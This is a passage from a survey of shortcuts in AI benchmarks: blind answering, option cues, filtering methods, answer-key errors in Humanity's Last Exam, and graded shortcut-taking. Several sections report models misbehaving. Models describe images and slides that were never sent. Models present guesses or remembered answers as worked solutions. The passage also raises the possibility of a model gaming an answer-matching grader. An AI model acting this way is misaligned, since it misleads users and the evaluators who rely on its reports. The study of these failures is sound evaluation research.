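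### Shortcut or knowledge of the law

A candidate who can pick out the one true statement of law from three false ones knows a good deal of law, so much of GPT-5.6's blind score may be legitimate if the exam is meant to measure legal knowledge. But people usually want a legal benchmark to support a stronger claim, that a model can find the rule that answers a particular question. For that purpose, picking the true statement without seeing the question is a knowledge-based shortcut.

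Some correct blind answers may also come from recognizing legal style rather than knowing the law. "Various everyday transactions" doesn't sound like legal language, and a reader familiar with legal prose might reject it without knowing the rule. Blind scores from Ukrainian lawyers would help show how much an expert can infer from the options alone, but Ovcharov had none.

Ovcharov tried to repair the exam by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the same area of law, so that each option was legally true in some context. On 197 items, Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2 to 74.6. The repair failed, but these results suggest that Sonnet had been relying heavily on telling real law from invented law.

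The repair failed because Sonnet's score fell below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The replacement options resembled one another, which left the correct answer as the odd one out, and Sonnet tended to avoid it. Ovcharov says that such a set is as exploitable as the original, because a test-taker can do the opposite of what the model does. I think this is too strong. If Sonnet's choice is right 16.8 percent of the time, a test-taker who avoids it and guesses among the other three options would score only 27.7 percent. The danger is greater if a model learns to pick the odd one out.

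Ovcharov also had Sonnet write new wrong options. Without seeing the questions, Sonnet scored 38.1 percent on 113 items with its own wrong options and 27.4 percent with the human-written originals. The difference could be due to chance, but SWAG's machine-written wrong endings also helped models guess the right answer.

LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams, has 1,655 four-option questions in which each option, such as "i and iii", refers to numbered statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent without the question, slightly below chance, and 80.8 and 64.2 percent with it. Ovcharov concludes that the format makes LEXam immune to being answered without the question. But hiding the question also hides the legal statements, which stay visible in the judges' exam. A fairer comparison would keep the numbered statements and hide only the rest of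 the question. Models that can recognize true statements of law might then do well on LEXam too.

### Repairs that keep the options

Before releasing GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its designers took explicit measures to stop the options from giving away the answers. That protection was hard to keep when others expanded the benchmark into SuperGPQA, a larger set written with help from language models. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer SuperGPQA from the options alone, as they had done with HellaSwag, and it scored 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for chance.

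Some attempts to repair existing benchmarks have made this problem worse. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that uses GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the total from four options to ten. Models trained with the same method scored 39 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could do well by picking the odd one out. An official revision has only one wrong option per question, and the trained model scored 83 percent on it, where chance is 50.

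These figures show how much a model could learn from the options, but they don't separate crude cues from good inference. BenchMarker, the toolkit that Balepur and colleagues used to audit HellaSwag, tries to separate them by checking whether a model that answers without seeing the question can also guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, three strong models voting together answered 83 percent of the original items blind. After the researchers set aside the items whose question the models had guessed, only 6 percent counted as having a shortcut. That figure may be too low, because BenchMarker also found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that seems to infer a question could be remembering it.

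Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models across 12 benchmarks. The models' average scores ranged from 53 to 88 percent, so this result supports comparisons between models of very different ability but is weak evidence about close competitors. Removing items with two or more writing errors did move some models by up to two places.

BenchMarker also found new flaws in MMLU-Pro. The share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7 to 17 percent, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10 to 22 percent. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the official answer is "zero", but a machine-written "wrong" option is that the number "does not change". Models lose points on this question because they must choose between two correct answers.

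Filtering can still be useful for other purposes, such as making benchmarks smaller. SMART filtering, introduced in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), uses seven open models from different organizations. It removes most of the items that all seven answer correctly with high confidence, any that all seven answer confidently without the question, and some near-duplicates. This shrank ARC by 69 percent, MMLU by 43 percent and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 34 percent, while the rankings of 29 models hardly changed.

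The filtered tests also agreed slightly better, on the whole, with people's preferences. The correlation between ARC scores and Arena leaderboard ratings rose from 0.783 to 0.845, while a random subset of the same size gave 0.774. For MMLU it rose only from 0.764 to 0.776, and for CommonsenseQA it fell slightly. But the blind test accounted for few of the removals, between 0 and 4.4 percent of each benchmark. These results are therefore good evidence that researchers can save money by dropping easy items, but not that SMART filtering removes shortcuts.

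Cao and colleagues also filtered with a group of models, removing items that the models answered blind in at least two of four shuffled orders. Scores on HellaSwag fell by an average of 23 points. They reported scores for the same models they had filtered with, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining items a held-out model could still answer blind.

Another approach keeps every item and changes the scoring. Ovcharov recommends publishing each model's blind score, corrected for any tendency to favor certain answer positions, beside its ordinary score. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, propose a metric for how much the question contributes to a model's choice. These measures have an advantage over a filter because researchers can recompute them for every new model.

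### Taking the options away

Answer options can raise a model's score even when it has the question. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options. Showing the options only after the model has finished reasoning may therefore be a simple partial fix.

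Chandak and colleagues remove the options. In their method, answer matching, a model writes its own answer to the question, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the official one. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the question.

They measured how well different scoring methods agree with correct grading, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They used difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a program can check the written answers exactly. Answer matching with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. In most of the multiple-choice errors, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. Asking the model to judge each option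 separately, which prevents it from comparing them, raised agreement only to 0.43.

People graded the written answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and for GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. When recent models judged whether written answers matched the reference answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their answers, and the best model tested scored about 60 percent. A benchmark that looked close to saturation could therefore still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

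Unlike a filter, this method doesn't depend on which model is strongest at the time, because even a better model has no options to search for cues. A model could still have memorized the answer, though. The method also doesn't suit every question, since many exam questions only make sense with their options ("Which of the following...") or have several acceptable answers. Dropping these questions more than halved the two benchmarks and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Free answers also test whether a model can recall something, which is harder than recognizing it, and an exam's designers may have wanted to test recognition.

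The matching model could become a new weak point. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the model being tested could fool it, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a high score only under answer matching will arouse suspicion.

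## Image and video questions answered without the picture (2024–2026)

Multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images or video, can often answer a question about a picture from general knowledge alone. MMMU, a widely used benchmark of college-level questions with images, includes a question about a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, a farmers' organization in nineteenth-century America. The question asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support. Llama-3-70B, a model that cannot process images, correctly answered "Western farmers".

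### Filtering with text-only models

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested text-only models on six image benchmarks. Some questions needed only general knowledge ("What is the capital of Nebraska?"), and some contained their own answer ("What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"). Gemini Pro scored 42.9 percent on MMMU without images, compared with 22.1 percent for random guessing.

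The researchers built a cleaner benchmark, MMStar, from the same six sources. They gave every question to eight text-only models and kept it only if two or fewer answered correctly, which cut 22,401 questions to 11,607. Even if all eight models guessed at random among four options, three or more would be right on 32 percent of the questions, so the filter probably deleted many sound questions too. Losing them does little harm because so many questions remain to choose from. Three experts then picked 1,500 questions that they judged to need the image.

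On the finished benchmark, 22 text-only models scored between 7.2 and 26.4 percent, where chance was 24.6. The researchers took this as confirmation that MMStar requires vision, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because eight of the 22 models had been used to filter the questions, and many of the low scores probably reflect refusals to answer. The smallest model scored highest, and the researchers suspected that it refused least often.

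Refusals also distort the paper's measure of contamination. The measure is a multimodal model's blind score minus the score of the language model it was built from, on the theory that any gain came from seeing test items during multimodal training. Monkey-Chat had the largest value on MMStar, 17.6 points, but its blind score was at chance level, 24.8 percent, and its base model had scored only 7.2 percent.

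Small models still score low on MMStar without the images. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports blind scores of 29.2 and 26.6 percent for two models with seven to eight billion parameters.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cleaned MMMU with a filter less affected by lucky guesses. Four text-only models answered each question ten times, and the researchers deleted any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. A model guessing among four options would get only 2 percent of questions right that often. From the remaining questions, the researchers drew 60 in each of 30 subjects. Experts then used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to help increase the number of options from four to ten, and dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.

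MMMU-Pro also presents each question as a photo or screenshot that includes the question text. This makes the test harder but doesn't remove shortcuts, because a model that can read the text can still answer without using the diagram beside it.

Most of the added difficulty came from the extra options. GPT-4o scored 69.1 percent on MMMU, 64.7 on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0 with ten options and 49.7 on the screenshots. Two years later, the difference between MMMU and MMMU-Pro scores had mostly disappeared. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8 percent on MMMU and, with tools, 84.6 on MMMU-Pro. Yue and colleagues had estimated that human experts would score between 73 and 85 percent.

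How many MMMU-Pro questions can be answered without the image depends on which models are tested. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) tested a group of open models with up to about 12 billion parameters without images. It counted a question as solvable if the models' average score on it was at least two thirds. By that standard, 264 of 900 MMMU questions were solvable (29 percent), but only 162 of the 1,730 in MMMU-Pro (9 percent). The 2024 filter still works against models of that size.

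Newer commercial models can answer more questions without the picture. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models from different companies only the text of 18 benchmarks, eight times per question. The models averaged 51.2 percent on MMMU and 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. The researchers removed 40.7 percent of the 23,250 questions as answerable from text, then removed those that nearly every model solved with the image. Human reviewers rejected 1,569 of the remaining 8,831 questions (18 percent) because of wrong answer keys, ambiguity or unreliable scoring. Bad questions made up a large share of what was left after filtering, as expected from the arithmetic of label errors.

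Benchmark designers still filter this way. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a test of visual perception, checks each candidate question without its image. It also removes questions that models answer too easily, but it doesn't name the models used for this step, so readers can't tell whether it also ranks those models.

### Describing images that nobody sent

In March 2026, a team at Stanford University published tests of the leading commercial models on six image and video benchmarks, with the images removed and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The team didn't tell the models that the images were missing. The models seldom objected, and often described an image in detail. In a separate test, the team asked what tissue was visible on a microscope slide that it had not attached. GPT-5 answered kidney tissue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The team called this behavior "mirage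 reasoning".

On average, the models kept roughly 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On one of the benchmarks, which consists of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80 percent with images would keep more than 60 percent of its accuracy by guessing at random.

Without the images, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 percent on MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 44.6. These scores are 55 to 73 percent of what the models scored with images. The study describes the questions as having four options, so chance was 25 percent and the models did not face the ten-option format that Yue and colleagues had introduced. The results therefore test only the filter, which left in many questions that these models could answer without the images.

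The wording of the prompt also matters. In a second condition, the team told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The team attributes the drop to hidden patterns that a model uses when it answers as if it can see an image, but not when it is told to guess. The experiment doesn't establish this cause, and a model told that the image is missing may simply answer more cautiously. Either way, a filter that prompts models to guess will miss some questions that they can answer without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead looks for signs of such answers in a model's internal state.

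Some of the blind success may come from memory. The team found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind scores on two benchmarks, which suggests that the model had learned something about them in training.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter text model that cannot take images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the training set of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. On the private test set, it beat every leading multimodal model and the human radiologists. The comparison with the radiologists favors the model, since they had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's own questions. But the result is damaging for the benchmark, because statistical shortcuts learned from those questions were enough to reach the top of its ranking. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test before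 fine-tuning.

### B-Clean and the part played by luck

The Stanford team's remedy is a filter called B-Clean. It first tests all the models being compared without the images, and removes every question that at least one of them answers correctly. The same models then answer the remaining questions with the images. Because all the models are used for filtering, the disadvantage of losing questions answered correctly doesn't fall on just one of them.

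The team applied B-Clean to MMMU-Pro and two five-option benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). The table shows accuracy with images before and after cleaning, and the share of questions B-Clean would have removed if three models had all guessed at random.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
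| Questions after | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| Removed | 75% | 74% | 77% |
| Removed by three random guessers | 58% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The row for random guessers follows from a short calculation. A question with $K$ options survives one guesser with probability $1-1/K$, so $n$ independent guessers remove a share of

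$$1-\left(1-\frac1K\right)^n$$

If three models guess independently at random, the chance that at least one is right is 58 percent on a four-option question and 49 percent on a five-option question. B-Clean would therefore have deleted about half of a perfect benchmark.

A hypothetical example shows how this inflates the MMMU-Pro figure. If all three models used a shortcut on the same 30 percent of the questions and guessed on the rest, each could score 47.5 percent blind, close to the actual scores. B-Clean would then remove 70 percent of the questions, although only 30 percent had a shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed after cleaning, which is consistent with many of the deleted questions being sound.

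Each model added to the filter removes more questions through lucky guesses. If a question is dropped whenever any model answers it correctly, ten models guessing at random would remove 94 percent of a four-option benchmark. Asking each model the same question several times, as Yue and colleagues did, would separate most lucky guesses from real shortcuts.

On MicroVQA, scores with images fell to between 15.4 and 23.2 percent after the deletions. They would have stayed above 60 percent if the deleted questions had been chosen at random, so luck can't fully explain the drop. Chance is 20 percent, and with only 240 questions, guessing would usually score between about 15 and 25 percent, so all three results are consistent with guessing.

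One possible reason is the effect that Ovcharov found when Claude Haiku scored below chance on the judges' exam. Models may often stick to their blind answers when they get the image, and B-Clean keeps only questions on which those answers were wrong. Questions that are unusually hard or have wrong answer keys would also make up a larger share of those that remain. The low scores may therefore understate how well the models can use the images.

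Cleaning changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and, in the other direction, on MedXpertQA-MM. After cleaning, they were only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart on the two benchmarks, too little to separate two models on about 500 questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

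The Stanford team warns that B-Clean may leave some shortcuts in place, and that its scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Adding a model requires filtering the benchmark again and retesting all the others.

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tried B-Clean with a held-out model on two benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. One of them, MM-AU, always asks "What is the cause of the accident?", and one answer pattern is correct 234 times. On MM-AU, where chance is 20 percent, four multimodal models averaged 53.3 percent without the video and 48.6 percent with it.

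B-Clean filtered the questions using two models of seven to eight billion parameters. The blind score of LLaVA-OneVision, a model of similar size that was not used in the filtering, fell from 45.7 to 15.0 percent on MM-AU and from 50.1 to 21.8 percent on the other benchmark, VRU-Accident, where chance is 25 percent. The filtering therefore removed shortcuts that this model had relied on too. The experiment doesn't show whether the cleaned sets would also stop a much stronger model from answering blind, which the filter on the judges' exam failed to do.

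Korkut and colleagues prefer a score that also accounts for whether the video helps. The score is three text-only models' confidence in the right answer minus the amount by which the video raises two multimodal models' probability for that answer. A question that a model guessed correctly can therefore stay if the video helps. On MM-AU, LLaVA-OneVision had done no better with the video than without it. After the researchers removed high-scoring questions, it scored 37.8 percent with the video and 30.4 percent without. This method has its own bias toward questions whose videos current models can already use.

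The problem extends beyond traffic videos. On three general video benchmarks (VideoMME, LongVideoBench and MLVU), three small models scored 39 to 44 percent without the video and 53 to 68 percent with it. Chance was between 21 and 25 percent.

### Training on the test set

A blind test doesn't show what a model could learn to answer by studying the benchmark's patterns, as the small X-ray model did. Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test to find those patterns before a benchmark's release. Most new benchmarks have no training set, so the method trains on the test questions themselves:

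1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat this until each part has been the fifth part once.

This is ordinary cross-validation, and it ensures that no model is scored on a question it trained on. Each question $x$ gets a bias score $s(x)$. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the model's answer is. To separate what the model learned from what it knew already, the researchers subtract its score before fine-tuning, $s_0(x)$:

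$$\Delta s(x)=s(x)-s_0(x)$$

A high $s(x)$ can come from either kind of shortcut, but a high $\Delta s(x)$ points to a statistical one.

The researchers ran the test with Qwen2-7B on five benchmarks. VSI-Bench asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about photographs. Programs generated many of these questions from templates. The table gives average scores in percent, with small rounding differences. The last column shows GPT-4o's accuracy without images on multiple-choice questions, which the researchers scored differently.

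| | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5 percent), so an ordinary blind test would have shown little difference between them. But training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

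The patterns in the template benchmarks are easy to see. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". A book is one of the two objects in 64 of CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, and it is the right answer to 60 of them. The researchers also trained a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the type of object in the question. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object. VSI-Bench's dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 centimeters with a standard deviation of only 3.4.

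MMMU showed the opposite pattern. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of them correctly without the image. Most of the correct answers given without the image must therefore come from knowledge the models already had. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports scores by subject for GLM-5.2, a language model to which the researchers had added vision. In accounting, where the image often contains figures that the question leaves out, the model scored 36.7 percent without the image and 56.7 percent with it. In art, its score fell from 63.3 percent without the image to 56.7 percent with it. MMMU's validation set has about 30 questions per subject, so the art scores differ by only two questions.

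These shortcuts matter even if developers never train on the test itself. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned the multimodal model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. The score with video alone would therefore have overstated how much the model had improved at judging space.

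### What pruning can remove

The researchers can then delete the questions with the highest scores. Their algorithm, iterative bias pruning, alternates between scoring and deleting questions, as AFLite does, but its diagnostic model is given only the text.

The researchers made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the cleaned version they released, with handwritten filters for each type of question instead of this algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for that type of object. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54 percent.

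To check that the choice of questions mattered, they also deleted the same number at random. They compared the results by the vision gap, a model's score with the video minus its blind score. These are the results for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B:

| | Removed | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
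| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters lowered the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 percent and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7 percent. Random removal had no such effect, so the filters had removed questions that the model was answering from patterns in the text. The algorithm worked less well, and when it ranked all multiple-choice questions together instead of by type, the gap between the two scores stayed at 12.4 points.

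The benefit also depends on the model. The gap widened by more than three points for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest original blind scores, and it shrank slightly for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. This makes sense because removing shortcuts has little effect on a model that never learned them.

On MMMU, the researchers ranked questions by $\Delta s(x)$ and removed 100 of the 900 in the validation set. The pruning did no better than chance. It raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, while removing 100 questions at random, repeated 1,000 times, gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8.

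Statistical shortcuts are easier to remove because they depend on the benchmark as a whole. Suppose 55 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2". A model that always answers "2" scores 55 percent. If the designer deletes 40 of those 55 questions, the same strategy scores 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. The remaining questions are unchanged, but the pattern no longer helps any model, including future ones. Deleting all 55 would create a new pattern, in which "2" is never correct.

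Knowledge-based shortcuts have no such common source. Deleting the question about Nebraska's capital doesn't make a question about the Grange any harder. Each question has to be removed separately, and which ones need removing depends on what a particular model knows. A stronger model knows more, so it will find shortcuts in questions that a weaker filtering model left in. This would explain why MMMU-Pro looks fairly free of shortcuts when tested with small open models, and much less so with GPT-5.1.

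The MMMU experiment only weakly supports this account. The researchers ranked questions by $\Delta s(x)$, which subtracts whatever Qwen2-7B already knew, so their filter did not target knowledge-based shortcuts. They also note that the control is weak, since the same model's gap had barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

Even for statistical shortcuts, there is no single correct list of questions to delete. The random forest marked 1,000 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the language model marked 200. Only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. When the researchers replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, about 60 percent of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. They did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so nobody knows how much of the original pattern remains or whether the deletions created new patterns.

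Asking for written answers, as Chandak and colleagues did with text benchmarks, may avoid much of this work. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks, including AI2D, and had models answer in their own words. Six small open models answered 40 to 69 percent of the original questions correctly with the image, but only 5 to 9 percent without it. The researchers ran the blind test only on small models, though, and a larger one could presumably still answer some questions from memory, such as who supported the Grange.

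Multiple-choice questions can also work if they depend on details that only the image contains. On the closed questions in *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical images, five models without the image averaged 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random answers scored 0.180.

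## Exams built from what current models fail (2025–2026)

By the end of 2024, MMLU was saturated, with leading models scoring above 90 percent. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built a replacement from questions that the best models at the time got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes this benchmark, usually called HLE, which has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Each has a short answer that a grader can check. About a quarter are multiple choice, and 14 percent need an image.

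Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the project's leaderboard page, each question went through these steps:

1. The contributor submitted the question, and several leading models tried to answer it.
2. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models failed. A multiple-choice question went forward only if they did no better than guessing.
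3. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored the question and suggested improvements.
4. The organizers and a second group of experts approved or rejected it.

The models failed on about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions. The organizers accepted 2,700 for the public exam and kept another set private. They later removed some questions and replaced others, which brought the public total to 2,500.

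A filter like this raises the share of label errors, as in the earlier 1,000-item example. Expert reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but they did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and many of the questions were too hard to check in that time.

### From 8 to 74 percent

In the January 2025 paper, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full exam, with 8.0 percent. The models used to filter the questions didn't score exactly zero, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Phan and colleagues kept the questions these models got right on a later attempt, and warned against reading small changes near zero as progress. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

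The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, which usually include web search and the ability to run code, and o1 did not. R&D World (2026) lists scores for four models from mid-2026 with and without tools. Tools added 5.5 points for Claude Mythos 5 (59.0 to 64.5 percent) and 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 (41.4 to 52.2 percent). If tools helped Claude Fable 5.2 about as much, most of the rise since January 2025 came from something else.

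Some of the early rise must be rebound, since the models used for filtering started near zero by design. But rebound can't explain why the 2026 models differ from one another by tens of points, because none of them was used for filtering. Changes in grading probably matter little. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, made its graders more robust on HLE and some other tests, it reported only a slight increase in its overall scores.

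Looking up answers is harder to rule out. In April 2025, the organizers flagged questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, checked them by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This filter also depended on the models of its time, and a better search agent can find answers they missed. Developers now take their own precautions. According to an online digest of the Claude Mythos Preview model card, Anthropic blocked web pages known to discuss HLE, had another model check the transcripts for retrieved answers, and counted confirmed cases as wrong.

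These checks can't detect answers that a model memorized in training. The public questions have been online since early 2025, and the organizers created the private set partly to measure this kind of overfitting. A model that has memorized the public questions should do worse on private ones of equal difficulty. But Scale Labs publishes no scores on the private set, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from memorization and how much from better reasoning or wider knowledge.

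### Auditing the answer key

Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers, and with about 18 percent in a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score between 82 and 85 percent. Some of the disagreements are probably the experts' errors, so such a model may score higher.

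In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts decided how to classify it. They passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as released. They corrected another 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, often because nobody available had the expertise to settle them.

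Many corrections changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73 percent figure is not the share of official answers that were wrong. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after correction for four of the models tested. The "changed" columns cover questions where the experts altered the problem or the official answer.

| | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
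|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the changed ones, so about a quarter of the text-only questions must have had their problem or answer changed. After correction, those questions were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 got 52.5 percent of them right, compared with about 40 percent of the unchanged ones. Many probably passed the original filter because they were faulty rather than difficult.

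The size of the gains is less certain, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct. That could have biased some corrections toward answers models tend to give. One of their example corrections is also debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics cards introduce small numerical differences. The corrected answer, exactly 1, is right in theory, but an engineer measuring a real system might well find a rate below 1.

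Label errors had lowered the scores of all four models on HLE, but correcting the errors did not change their ranking. On the filtered sets that Phang and colleagues studied, by contrast, scores fell into a narrow band.

Other difficult exams have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six physics benchmarks they audited. Once these flaws were accounted for, frontier models performed strongly on all six benchmarks.

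HLE's makers have responded with two versions of the benchmark. They keep correcting HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned selection of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools and includes its 272 image questions, but its test of the original HLE uses only the 2,158 questions without images. In October 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond. Because the two tests use different questions, that score can't show how much of the rise in HLE scores was genuine.

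Artificial Analysis also filters CritPt, a physics benchmark, but with a gentler rule. It drops the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models all solved on each of five attempts. Each of the seven loses the same 30 correct answers, so their scores fall but their ranking can't change. A model that had solved 50 of the 70 problems (71 percent), for example, would now score 20 out of 40 (50 percent).

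### Right answers by the wrong method

A perfect answer key would not rule out shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, "solution hacking", in which a model gets the correct answer but replaces the expected reasoning at an essential step with something like a guess, a search, or a remembered answer that it checked against the question. A method that differs from the official one does not count as a hack if experts would regard it as a proper way to solve the problem.

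In one case, a model had to find the longest closed route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as already known, tested it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it for 1,038, although three small examples can't establish a general formula. In another case, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It thought of thallium sulfate, confirmed that the metal made up 81 percent of the mass, and stopped without calculating the percentage for the carbonate (87 percent) or the nitrate (77 percent).

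To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from 11 models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from HLE and olympiad-level sources. They also had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without knowing which model wrote them or an automatic judge's verdict. They used 180 of these to tune a panel of three judging models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) and the other 120 to test it. The panel decides by majority vote, but no model judges its own solutions. When a panel model wrote the solution, the other two must agree before it counts as a hack.

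The panel agreed with the experts on 75 percent of solutions. This is only 10 percentage points more than a judge that always answered "clean" would have achieved, because the experts considered 65 percent of the solutions clean. Compared with such a judge, the panel did much better in mathematics (80 against 54 percent), somewhat better in physics (82 against 74), and slightly worse in chemistry (65 against 67).

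It missed 39 percent of the hacks that experts had found and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. Because it flagged fewer solutions overall than the experts did, Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds. That doesn't follow for every model. If the true share of hacks is $r$, a panel with these error rates will report

$$0.61\,r+0.17\,(1-r)$$

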